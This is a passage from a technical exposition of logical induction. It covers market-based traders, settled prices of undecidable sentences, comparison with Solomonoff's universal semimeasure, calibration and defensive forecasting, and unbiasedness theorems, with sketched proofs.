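The proof again uses one trader for each k. Trader k buys shares of any φₙ priced below 1/(k + 1) dollars and stops when it owns k + 1 shares in total. The shares may be of different sentences, but all the φₙ together are consistent with Γ, so on every day some plausible world makes them all true and every share worth a dollar. If the settled prices had no common lower bound above zero, each trader would fill its quota for at most a dollar and then be at least k dollars ahead in such a world. Combining the traders as before would give unlimited profits.

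This theorem also makes it safe to condition a logical inductor on a theory. A conditional probability is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the condition. As one adds the axioms of PA one by one, the denominators stay above some fixed ε > 0 in the limit, so the fractions remain well behaved.

### Comparison with the universal semimeasure

The bits b₁, b₂, b₃, … also allow a comparison with the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff began in 1964. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence from the earlier bits, without knowing what produces them. Suppose that a universal machine receives random coin tosses as its program and prints bits as it runs. Let M(σ) be the probability that its output begins with the finite string σ. M(σ) is high if a short program produces σ, since random tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one.

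M is a *semimeasure*, not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more. The probabilities of the two continuations, M(σ0) and M(σ1), can therefore add up to less than M(σ). M is *universal* because it *dominates* every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, meaning that M is never less than some positive constant times that semimeasure. So M gives a positive probability to every computable sequence and predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited total error. No program can compute M exactly, but we can approximate it from below by running more and more programs and adding up their probabilities.

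Write P∞(σ) for the settled price of the sentence that the bit stream begins with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 with

P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ)

for every finite string σ. The settled prices thus take over the virtues of M as a predictor. For instance, if we condition on bits that follow a computable pattern, the resulting predictions learn the pattern.

In the proof, the kth trader buys shares in strings whose price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of their value under M. Each cent it spends raises its M-weighted average payout by at least 2(k + 1) cents. If the theorem failed, the trader would eventually reach an average payout of at least k + 1 dollars while spending at most one dollar. Some bit stream must pay out at least as much as the average. Γ doesn't constrain the bits, so that stream belongs to a plausible world, and the combined traders would again profit without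 limit.

M does not dominate P∞ in return, since for every constant C some string σ has P∞(σ) > C · M(σ). Garrabrant and colleagues prove this using two sets of programs, those that halt with output 0 and those that halt with output 1. Like the theorems and refutable sentences of PA, these sets are recursively inseparable. A *separator* is a bit stream whose nth bit is 0 if the nth program outputs 0 and 1 if it outputs 1. A program can list these requirements, so by uniform non-dogmatism the set of separators has positive weight under P∞.

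Separators have no weight under M. Suppose they had a weight of 10 per cent. Choose a length such that the beginnings of separators, up to that length, carry at most 12 per cent in total. To decide the nth bit, approximate M from below until continuations of these beginnings with a total weight of 8 per cent have appeared, and take the bit value with the majority of that weight. If this value were wrong, at least 4 of the 12 per cent would belong to streams that are not separators. That would leave at most 8 per cent for the separators, which contradicts the assumed 10 per cent. The majority values would therefore form a computable separator, which is impossible.

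This argument does not apply to P∞ because the daily prices can fall as well as rise, so the price on a given day is not a guaranteed lower bound on the limit. An approximation from below never decreases, so once it has assigned 8 per cent of the weight, that 8 per cent is certain to remain.

### Choosing the settled price in advance

These results don't determine the settled price of b₁, which can be 10 cents, 50 cents or 90 cents. More generally, suppose that in every world exactly one sentence on a finite list is true, and that each sentence is consistent with Γ. Then for any positive rational numbers that add up to 1, one for each sentence, some logical inductor over Γ has exactly those numbers as its settled prices.

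The simplest list is an independent sentence φ and its negation. Suppose we want φ to settle at 0.9 and "not φ" at 0.1. The construction starts from LIA and adds one trader to TradingFirm, the combination of all efficiently computable traders. If the price of φ is p, the added trader buys 0.9 − p shares of φ when p is below 0.9 and sells p − 0.9 shares when p is above it. It trades "not φ" the same way, with a target of 0.1. Unlike the other traders, it has no budget limit.

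Suppose that φ costs 80 cents today and "not φ" costs 20. The added trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not φ". If φ is true, it gains 2 cents on each order, or 4 cents in total. If φ is false, it loses 8 cents on each, or 16 cents in total. We can average these results with the target probabilities as weights:

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents.

In dollars, this equals (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)², the sum of the squared distances between prices and targets. This formula holds at any other prices, so the weighted average of the trader's gains never falls, and it rises on every day that the prices differ from their targets.

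But this average can't exceed 3 dollars. The ordinary traders' budgets limit their combined losses to 2 dollars, and MarketMaker still limits the gains of TradingFirm as a whole to 1 dollar, so the added trader can gain at most 3 dollars in any plausible world. The squared distances on all days therefore add up to at most 3. On a day when the price of φ is at least 10 cents away from 90 cents, the average rises by at least 1 cent. There can be at most 300 such days, although we can't tell from this argument which days they are. The same calculation gives a finite limit for any smaller distance, so the price of φ converges to 90 cents.

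The result is still a logical inductor, because the added trader's losses are limited too. Its weighted average is never negative, and it is never more than 3 dollars ahead if φ is true, so it is never more than 27 dollars behind if φ is false (0.9 × 3 = 0.1 × 27). If φ is true, it is never more than 33 cents behind. The ordinary traders can win this money and the few dollars that the rest of TradingFirm can lose, so their winnings are limited.

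The independence of φ is essential here because it ensures that every day there is a plausible world where φ is true and another where it is false. If Γ refuted φ, only worlds where φ is false would remain. The added trader would keep buying worthless shares of φ and lose money without limit, and ordinary traders could profit from those losses forever. Non-dogmatism similarly requires every target to be above zero.

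A second inductor, with the targets reversed, settles φ at 0.1. Both inductors can learn from the same theorems in the same order. Their prices agree in the limit on every decidable sentence but differ by 80 cents on φ. Someone with access to both markets could buy φ for about 10 cents in one, sell it for about 90 in the other, and keep about 80 cents whether or not φ is true. The criterion doesn't cover such trades because it applies to one market at a time.

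Longer lists work in the same way. The table of completions above assigns the invented weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the sentences "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A". In every world, exactly one of these sentences is true, so one inductor settles on these weights and another on 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

### Finitely many questions, but not infinitely many

In mathematical terms, the general result for bit streams is that the limits of logical inductors are *dense* in the set of all probability distributions under *weak convergence*. Two distributions are close in this sense if they give nearly the same averages to finitely many chosen continuous functions of the stream. A continuous function of a bit stream depends almost entirely on some finite number of bits, so closeness depends only on the probabilities of finitely many cases, and one added trader can fix those.

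For any infinite bit stream and any finite number of bits, say the first billion, there is an inductor that settles on a probability of 99.9 per cent that those bits match the stream.

Density fails under *strong convergence*, which requires probabilities to converge for every measurable set of streams, including sets that no finite number of bits can describe. Let W be a stream that no program can compute even in the limit, meaning that no program can keep revising its guess about each bit so that the guess eventually stays correct. Such streams exist because there are uncountably many streams and only countably many programs. Every logical inductor gives W a probability of exactly 0 in the limit, so none comes close to the distribution that gives W a probability of 1.

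To see why, suppose an inductor gave W a positive probability in the limit. After a long enough beginning of W, W itself would have more than half of the total probability of all sequences that start that way. Each later bit of W would then be the value with more than half of the probability, given the bits before it. The inductor's daily prices are computable and converge, so a program could compare the two possible values every day, and its answer for each bit would eventually be right and stay right. This would make W computable in the limit after all.

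The settled prices of any finite number of independent sentences can thus be chosen arbitrarily. For an infinite number, a computable sequence of prices must be able to approach the chosen values, which must also respect uniform non-dogmatism and the comparison with M.

### Mixtures of inductors

The average of two ordinary probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so someone undecided between two priors can mix them. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question of Sam Eisenstat's by showing that the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. Let P be any logical inductor over PA, and let φₙ be the sentence that P prices φₙ below 50 cents on day n. Let P′ be a second inductor, built to withstand traders with enough time to compute P's prices. For large n, P prices φₙ at about 50 cents on day n, while P′ prices it close to $1 if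 it is true and close to $0 if it is false.

The average of the two is then about 75 cents for the true sentences and about 25 for the false ones. A trader can buy the sentences priced near 75, sell those priced near 25, wait until each is decided, and make about 25 cents each time. The average is therefore not a logical inductor, although both of its components are.

The limits do not form a convex set either, because there are only countably many logical inductors but uncountably many ways to mix two different limits, as a reply in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* explains. It remained an open question there whether every mixture with rational or computable weights is the limit of some inductor. For finitely many independent sentences, the construction with an added trader already provides rational intermediate prices. For example, one inductor settles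 φ at 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1.

### A choice of prior, or a criterion that is too weak?

One can see this freedom as just the familiar choice of a prior. Hutter and colleagues study which probabilities to give to further sentences when the probabilities of some are already known. They note that the available knowledge seldom singles out one answer, and they propose choosing the distribution with *minimum relative entropy*, which roughly means adding as little information as possible to a starting distribution. Logical inductors are in a similar position. Their only evidence about φ is the list of theorems, and no theorem decides φ. Where its price settles must therefore depend partly on how the inductor is constructed, whether through an added trader or through the order in which TradingFirm lists its traders.

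This seems right for b₁, which has no truth value and so cannot have an inaccurate price. Preferring a settled price of 0.5 to 0.9 because it seems more neutral is a preference for symmetry, which the criterion does not include.

However, the comparison with priors is less reassuring than it sounds. People usually tolerate different priors because shared evidence tends to bring the resulting opinions together. In the example, the two inductors' settled prices for an independent sentence still differ even though they already reflect every theorem.

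*Universal Inductors*, which introduces logical induction for bit streams, leaves open whether the limits of any two inductors always dominate each other. If they do, any set of streams that has probability zero under one inductor has probability zero under all of them, and choosing an inductor would be much like choosing a universal machine in Solomonoff's theory. Otherwise, one inductor may assign positive probability to a set of streams to which another assigns zero.

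The freedom looks more like a defect when φ is an arithmetical sentence that is true in the standard model. An inductor that settles such a sentence at 0.1 satisfies the criterion just as well as one that settles it at 0.9. The added trader relies on a number that somebody wrote into its program, not on evidence or argument. Anyone who thinks there can be good reasons for believing an arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't prove will want a criterion that distinguishes the two inductors.

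*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues, however, that the criterion is too strong in one respect. Suppose an inductor used its settled prices from the first day instead of learning them. No program could do this, but we can still ask whether a trader would exploit those prices. There are 2ᵐ bit strings of length m, and their prices add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. Each day a trader sells the shares it bought the day before and spends one dollar on the next string in a list of all strings. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When it holds shares in the cheapest string of length m, they are worth at least 2ᵐ dollars in the worlds where that string is correct. These possible gains grow without limit as m increases, so the trader exploits the prices.

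The settled probabilities therefore fail the criterion, although the daily prices that converge to them satisfy it. The post concludes that the criterion seems to restrict how prices approach their limit more than the limit itself. It suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of worlds with zero probability. The other would require the trader's wealth to grow to infinity and stay high, not just spike on particular days. A comment below the post sketches an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could spend 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, on longer and longer conjunctions whose probabilities shrink at least as fast as the amounts spent. If all the conjunctions were true, the trader would hold shares worth an infinite amount without ever having to sell.

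Neither proposal would narrow the range of settled prices, because both make exploitation harder and so admit more price sequences. No theorem of Γ will ever prove a price of 0.1 or 0.9 wrong for an independent sentence, so the idea of a trader who profits from bad prices can't provide a stricter rule for such sentences. That rule would have to come from outside the market, for example from minimum relative entropy or new axioms.

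## Calibration on sentences that are eventually decided

When the deductive process decides a sentence, we can compare the result with the sentence's earlier prices. A single result shows little, because a sentence fairly priced at 80 cents may still be false. But if an inductor prices thousands of sentences at about 80 cents, we can count how many of them Γ proves.

Prices are *calibrated* if, for every p that comes up often enough to check, the frequency of truth among the sentences priced near p is about p. This is a modest requirement. Suppose that the sentences in a sequence are alternately true and false, and compare three forecasters:

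| Forecaster | Price of true sentences | Price of false sentences | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |

The constant forecaster is calibrated because half of the sentences it prices at 0.5 are true, but no one can tell from the prices which half. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes constant forecasts of one half as well calibrated but poor.

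The average squared error in the last column, or Brier score, measures *accuracy*. It is the sum of the calibration error, which is the squared distance between each price and the frequency of truth at that price, and the variation in truth values among sentences with the same price. All of the constant forecaster's error comes from this variation, while all of the reversed forecaster's error is calibration error. Anyone who noticed the reversal could turn the reversed forecasts into perfect ones.

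The *bias* of a forecaster on a set of sentences is the average price minus the fraction of the sentences that are true. All three forecasters are unbiased on the whole sequence, since their prices average 0.5 and half of the sentences are true. Calibration is stricter, because it requires the bias to be close to zero on each group of sentences with similar prices. One can also test for bias on other groups, such as every tenth sentence.

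### Forecasters who learn each outcome

Much of the older theory of calibration is about weather forecasts. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning here that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, conditioned each day on everything observed so far. A test set of days can be chosen by any rule that includes or excludes each day before anyone knows its weather. Dawid proves that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set is infinite, the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days over the test set tends to zero.

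The test set could be the days with a forecast near 30 per cent, so a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Dawid sees this as a problem for coherence. Suppose that for years the temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median estimate on 80 per cent of days. Raising the estimates would seem sensible, but the forecaster's distribution already takes those years into account and still gives the next day's temperature an even chance of exceeding its median. A coherent forecaster therefore can't correct the forecasts because of a bad record.

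The conflict would disappear if some coherent distribution were calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, which Dawid thought doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, rules it out with a one-page argument. Suppose the chance of rain is x + ½ when the forecast x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is greater. Then no forecast matches the chance of rain it produces. For example, it rains on about 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent.

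Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes. Any deterministic forecaster will be poorly calibrated on some sequence, but one who randomises can bring forecasts and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on every sequence. This takes no knowledge of the subject being forecast, so calibration alone is not evidence of expertise.

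Logical inductors don't randomise. They avoid Oakes's objection by facing only continuous tests, an approach that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, apply to ordinary outcomes. In each round of their game, a gambler called Skeptic announces how many shares S(p) to buy at each possible forecast p, where S is a continuous function. The forecaster then chooses p, Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and Skeptic gains

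S(p) · (y − p).

If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster chooses that p and Skeptic gains nothing. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster chooses 1, and if S is negative everywhere, the forecaster chooses 0. Skeptic can't gain in either case. MarketMaker, the routine that sets prices in LIA, does much the same for many sentences at once.

To get calibrated forecasts, we give Skeptic a continuous strategy that would make unlimited profits from miscalibrated ones. Since Skeptic never profits, the forecasts must be calibrated. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes them as making predictions by correcting past mistakes. A strategy that tests only for overall bias lets useless forecasts pass. The forecaster can announce 1 whenever the sum of past outcomes exceeds the sum of past forecasts, and 0 whenever it falls short, and the two sums will never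 differ by more than 1.

Oakes's example needs the jump at x = ½, because every continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself leaves some x unchanged. Dawid's example has a similar jump, with the outcome being 1 exactly when the forecast is below ½. The self-referential sentence χ, true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, behaves the same way. Vovk and colleagues explain that defensive forecasts for such a sequence approach ½. Forecasts just below ½ are always too low and those at or just above it are always too high, but nobody can tell the two groups apart when reading the forecasts with finite precision.

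All of this work assumes that someone reveals the outcomes. Dawid's forecaster learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, and Reality announces each outcome at the end of the round. A logical inductor, however, may have to assign probabilities to a million sentences before the deductive process decides the first of them.

### Recurring calibration and recurring unbiasedness

Garrabrant and colleagues consider sequences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … of decidable sentences that an efficient program can write out. For example, φₙ could be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual form, Ack(1, 1) = 3, Ack(2, 2) = 7 and Ack(3, 3) = 61, but Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than anyone could write down. The sentences are still short because they contain the formula rather than the number. The calibration theorems concern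 Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, which the inductor often sets long before the deductive process decides the sentence.

Thm(φ) is 1 if Γ proves φ and 0 otherwise. We pick out part of a sequence by giving its nth sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the sentence, 0 leaves it out, and ½ counts it as half a sentence. The weights form an *efficient weighting* if they meet two conditions. They must add up to infinity, so that the selection never runs out. Each wₙ may depend on the prices up to day n, but only continuously and in a way that an efficient program can write out, as with a trader's orders.

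*Recurring Calibration* is about the sentences whose prices fall in some band from a to b, say from 79 to 81 cents. The weight is 1 for prices well inside the band and 0 for prices outside it, with a smooth rise near the edges. Suppose that prices return to the band often enough for these weights to add up to infinity. The frequency of truth among the selected sentences is

Fₙ = (w₁·Thm(φ₁) + … + wₙ·Thm(φₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

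If Fₙ converges as n grows, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still has a *limit point* between a and b, meaning a value to which it comes arbitrarily close infinitely often. So the frequency of truth among the 80-cent sentences could swing between 30 and 95 per cent forever, as long as it keeps returning to about 80, and there is no bound on the time between returns.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose that half of the sentences priced at 80 cents are simple identities, all true, and that 60 per cent of the others are true. The frequency of truth is 80 per cent overall, but the identities are 20 cents too cheap and the others 20 cents too expensive. *Recurring Unbiasedness* excludes such patterns. For every efficient weighting, the bias

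Biasₙ = (w₁·(P₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ·(Pₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

has 0 as a limit point, so if it converges, it converges to 0. If an efficient program can recognise the identities, it can give them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, and their price can't stay 20 cents too low. Recurring Calibration follows by choosing the weights for a price band. The average price of the selected sentences lies in the band, and the frequency of truth comes arbitrarily close to that average infinitely often.

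To prove Recurring Unbiasedness, suppose that from some day on, Biasₙ always stays below −20 cents, so the selected sentences are underpriced. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a family of traders that start on different days. The one that starts on day 999 buys 0.0001 · wₙ shares of φₙ each day and stops when it has bought one share in total, which takes at least 10,000 days. From day 1 until it stops, the selected sentences are worth over 20 cents more than their prices on average. The trader missed the first 998 days, but at no more than 0.0001 shares per day, those days can account for a difference of at most 10 cents. Once the deductive process has decided all the sentences it bought, the trader is at least 10 cents ahead. Traders that start later buy proportionally less per day, so the same calculation works for them.

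A profit of 10 cents does not count as exploitation, so another trader combines the family. It copies each member's trades, scaled so that its unsettled investments never total more than one share. Once a member's profit is certain in every plausible world, the combined trader can use that part of the one-share limit to copy another member. It can never lose more than a dollar, and its profits grow without limit.

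The bias therefore can't stay below any negative number forever. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that it can't stay above any positive number forever. As the weights accumulate, a single sentence changes the average less and less, so the bias can't jump across zero without coming close to it, and zero must be a limit point of the bias.

This proof requires that, from some day onwards, the sentences are always underpriced on average. If the bias drops to −20 cents only from time to time, a trader that starts buying during one of these periods may still be buying when most of the sentences are false, so its profit is not guaranteed.

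### Correlated clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the bias can keep oscillating even though every price is reasonable. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even", so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. Someone who can't predict these digits should give each sentence in a late cluster a probability of 50 per cent.

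Here is the record of such a forecaster, with invented truth values for the first five clusters:

| Cluster | Size | Truth value | Sentences so far | True so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 11 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 111 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 1,111 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 11,111 | 9.9% |

Each cluster contains about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far. At the end of a true cluster, at least 90 per cent of the sentences priced at 50 cents have been true. By the end of a later false cluster, that share has fallen to about 10 per cent or less. If true and false clusters both keep appearing, the frequency of true sentences never converges.

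The forecaster looks well calibrated only briefly, when the frequency of truth crosses 50 per cent. If the sixth cluster is true, this happens after 8,909 of its 100,000 sentences, and the frequency then climbs past 90 per cent. These crossings are enough for 0 to be a limit point of the bias. After five clusters, the forecaster has in effect made only five predictions, and the largest counts 10,000 times. A very poor record at a particular moment therefore does not prove that the prices were wrong.

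Statisticians would normally allow for such correlations by scoring conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the next sentence given the truth values of the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues see little use for this here, because one usually wants a sentence's unconditional probability. Computing that for the nth sentence from the conditional probabilities would mean summing over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of truth values for the first n − 1 sentences, and exponentially many small errors could make the answer useless.

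### Outcomes that arrive before the next bet

The bias does converge to zero if a weighting is sparse enough for each outcome to become available before the next selected sentence. Suppose that the weights are zero except on days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < …, where f(n) is always greater than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose also that a program can decide whether Γ proves the sentence from day f(n) in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). Then Biasₙ, defined as before, tends to 0 (*Unbiasedness From Feedback*).

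If the sentences were too cheap, a trader could start with a dollar, spend on each selected sentence in proportion to its current wealth, and sell the shares on the next selected day. By then the sentence's truth value is easy to compute, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price on that day is within any given distance of that value (1 or 0), with finitely many exceptions. The trader therefore gets approximately the true value of its shares without waiting for the deductive process to decide the sentence.

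For example, suppose that the selected sentences cost 50 cents and 90 per cent of them are true. For every dollar it has, the trader buys a tenth of a share. Its wealth grows by 5 per cent when the sentence is true and shrinks by 5 per cent when it is false. After 90 true sentences and 10 false ones, each dollar has become

1.05⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 48 dollars.

In general, let ε be the number of shares the trader buys per dollar for a sentence with weight 1. The proof shows that the logarithm of its wealth is at least

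ε · (w₁ + … + wₙ) · (−Biasₙ − 2ε) − C

for some constant C, where the sum and the bias run over the selected sentences it has already sold. If the bias fell below −3ε infinitely often, this quantity would exceed every bound. The trader's wealth might fall between those times, but it stays positive because the trader stakes only a fraction of it. Its total losses therefore never exceed the initial dollar, and it exploits the prices. Vovk and colleagues have Skeptic use the same kind of strategy, staking a fixed fraction of the current capital, to enforce the law of large numbers.

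The theorem also covers the clusters, provided the selection waits for each answer before choosing the next sentence. For example, we could take one sentence from an early cluster, wait until a program has had time to compute its digit, and then take one from whichever cluster the sequence has reached. The waits soon become extremely long, but we still select infinitely many sentences, and the bias on them tends to zero.

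### Sequences that look random

The theorems so far are about averages over many sentences. *Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies* is about the individual prices in a sequence that looks random to every efficient program. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the frequency of truth Fₙ converges to p for every efficient weighting. This means no efficient method can select sentences that are true more or less often than the rest, even using their prices. For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

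The natural frequency for "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" is 10 per cent. Nobody has proved that this sequence is pseudorandom, but if it is, then for any margin, say half a cent, the price of the nth sentence on day n is within that margin of 10 cents for all but finitely many n. Each price later goes to 1 dollar or to 0, as the price of every decidable sentence must, so 10 cents is the right price only until the answer is available.

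Suppose instead that the prices fell to 7 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a sentence whenever its price was that low. One in ten of those sentences would be true, so 100 shares would cost at most 7 dollars and pay about 10. The inductor couldn't avoid the loss by reserving the low prices for digits that are not 7s, because the low prices would then select sentences that are true less often than the rest, and pseudorandomness rules this out. In the proof, the numbers of shares the trader buys are an efficient weighting, so the fraction of its shares that pay out must converge to 10 per cent.

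The trader also has to limit its possible losses, because all the undecided sentences it has bought might be false, so it never holds more than one undecided share in total. On day n, it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the deductive process has decided the sentences it bought earlier, and it treats a sentence as undecided until this check succeeds. The trader may be idle for a very long time, but it can still exploit the market because exploitation has no time limit.

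A sequence that contains only theorems has frequency 1 under every weighting. The price of its nth sentence on day n must therefore tend to 1 as n grows, even if the proofs appear much later.

The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, since their frequency of truth doesn't converge even with equal weights. *Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies* deals with them by considering only *patient* weightings. For a function f of the kind used for feedback, a weighting is f-patient if the total weight from day n to day f(n) never exceeds some fixed constant. With f(n) = 10n, this stretch covers a whole cluster when n is the cluster's first day, so the cluster's total weight is at most that constant, however many sentences it contains.

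The varied theorem also allows the right price to differ from one sentence to the next. If the odd-numbered sentences were about whether a digit is even and the others about whether it is a 7, the right prices would alternate between 0.5 and 0.1. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be target prices that an efficient program can write out, and that may depend continuously on the market prices. Suppose that for some f, the average

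(w₁·(p₁ − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ·(pₙ − Thm(φₙ))) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to zero for every efficient weighting that is f-patient. Then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ tends to zero.

If no efficient method can predict the parity of the Ackermann digits, the clusters meet this condition with every pₙ equal to 0.5, and their prices on day n approach 50 cents. Suppose the prices stayed at 40 cents. A trader that bought a share of every sentence could lose 400 million dollars on one false cluster of a billion sentences. The trader in the proof instead buys at most one share in total, spread over any number of sentences. It buys more only after the deductive process has decided the sentences it bought earlier and the waiting time set by f has passed. A share from a true cluster gains 60 cents and a share from a false one loses 40, so the average gain is 10 cents per share, whatever the size of the clusters.

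### Where the proofs use decidability

All of these theorems assume that every φₙ is decidable. The proofs need this assumption for the step where a trader gets back the allowance it tied up in earlier purchases.

In the proof for pseudorandom sequences, the trader's holdings have to be valued in every plausible world W. Let Open(φ) be 1 while the trader still treats φ as undecided, and 0 afterwards. The proof uses the inequality

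W(φ) ≥ Thm(φ) − Open(φ),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If the sentence is still open, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the inequality holds trivially. Once the deductive process has decided the sentence, all plausible worlds agree with Thm(φ). The open shares never total more than one, so they can lower the trader's worth by at most a dollar. Every decidable sentence eventually stops being open, and the trader can then buy again.

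In the corresponding step of the proof of Recurring Unbiasedness, the combined trader waits for a profit to become certain in every plausible world. The proof calculates that profit by replacing each share's value in a particular world with the single value that Γ determines. Unbiasedness From Feedback has the even stronger requirement that a program can compute each truth value by the next selected day.

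The plausible worlds need to agree only on the value of the trader's holdings, not on each sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more general versions of the theorems for combinations of shares that have the same value in every world consistent with Γ. For example, one share of Con(PA) plus one share of its negation is always worth a dollar, although the value of a share of Con(PA) alone differs between worlds.

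If the trader in the pseudorandom proof buys half a share of Con(PA), that half of its allowance is never available again. In a sequence made up entirely of independent sentences, its purchases can never total more than one share. Because that total is finite, the purchases are not an efficient weighting, and the assumption about frequencies doesn't apply to them. The trader can gain at most a dollar, however wrong the prices are. If it ignored its limit and kept buying, its possible losses would grow without bound, as they did for the trader that bought Con(PA) every day at 50 cents.

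## Why calibration does not carry over to sentences that are never decided

The calibration theorems measure truth by Thm(φ), which is 1 if Γ proves φ and 0 otherwise. This is the right measure for decidable sentences, because every completion of Γ agrees with it. Completions disagree about independent sentences, so we have to choose what counts as true before we can check whether their prices are calibrated. We could count only theorems as true, use truth in the standard model, or require prices to be calibrated in every completion. Under each definition, there are sequences of sentences on which a logical inductor's prices stay away from the frequency of truth forever.

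These failures follow in a few steps from other theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, who don't spell out the steps. Except for theorems cited by name or author, the arguments below are unpublished derivations of this kind.

### Counting only theorems as true

Thm(φ) is 0 for every independent sentence φ, so its average over a sequence of such sentences is also 0. If the sequence repeats Con(PA) every day and the probability of Con(PA) settles at 0.7, the average probability tends to 0.7. The bias, which is the difference between these averages, then tends to 0.7 instead of 0.

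Lower prices wouldn't solve the problem, because Thm is also 0 for the negation of every independent sentence. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be any efficiently generated sequence of independent sentences, and let their negations form a second sequence. In every plausible world, exactly one sentence of each pair is true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns such relationships in a timely manner, so the prices of φₙ and "not φₙ" on day n add up to nearly 1 for all large n. The average prices of the two sequences therefore also add up to nearly 1 in the long run, while both frequencies are 0. At any late stage, at least one of the sequences has a bias of almost 0.5 or more.

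If φ is independent of PA, Thm is 0 for both φ and its negation, although exactly one of them is true. Thm records whether a proof exists, which is the subject of a different sentence, "PA proves φ". That sentence is false when φ is independent, but PA can't disprove it. To do so, PA would have to prove that φ is unprovable. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, this would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA doesn't prove the sentence either, on the usual assumption that it proves no falsehoods about the natural numbers. "PA proves φ" is therefore independent too, and its probability also settles above 0.

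### Truth in the standard model

For sentences of arithmetic, truth in the standard model is a much better candidate. It makes exactly one of φ and "not φ" true.

If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is false in the standard model, but PA doesn't refute it, so by non-dogmatism its price settles above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the deductive process never produces evidence against non-standard numbers. If the price settles at 30 cents and we list the sentence every day, the average price tends to 30 cents while the frequency of truth stays at 0, so the gap never closes. Another inductor's price might settle at a thousandth of a cent, which would make the gap harmless in practice, but no logical inductor over PA closes it completely.

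Setting the probability of "PA is inconsistent" to zero would remove the gap, but there would then be no sensible answer to the question of what else holds if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that non-dogmatic probabilities are easy to condition on a sentence that the theory has neither proved nor refuted, whereas conditioning dogmatic ones can cause trouble.

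The calibration theorems allow repetitions, so the same mistake can be counted every day, but a fairer test would use a different sentence each time. Let PA₀ be PA, and for each k let PAₖ₊₁ be PAₖ with the extra axiom that PAₖ is consistent. Let ψₖ be the sentence "PAₖ is inconsistent". In the earlier table of completions, which uses invented weights, ψ₀ is the negation of A and ψ₁ is the negation of B, with settled probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4.

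All these sentences are false in the standard model. The axioms of PA₀ are true of the natural numbers, so PA₀ is consistent. The extra axiom of PA₁ is therefore true, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. No two of the sentences are equivalent in PA, for the same reason that A and B are not.

Nevertheless, none of them can settle at a lower price than ψ₀, which settles at 30 cents in the example. This follows from limit coherence, because PA proves that ψ₀ implies all the others, just as it proves that B implies A.

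This concerns settled prices, however, and the calibration theorems are about the price of the nth sentence on day n. A theorem called *Affine Coherence* connects the two. An affine combination is a portfolio of cash and shares, such as −2 + φ + ψ. Write W(A) for the value of the portfolio A in a world W, Pₙ(A) for its price on day n, and P∞(A) for its settled price. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be portfolios that an efficient program can write out, with a fixed limit on the total amount of cash and shares in each. Then

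lim inf min W(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ),

where the minimum is over all worlds consistent with Γ. The lim inf of a sequence is its long-run floor. The sequence may dip below this floor, but it falls short by more than any given margin only finitely often. A mirror-image statement holds for long-run ceilings.

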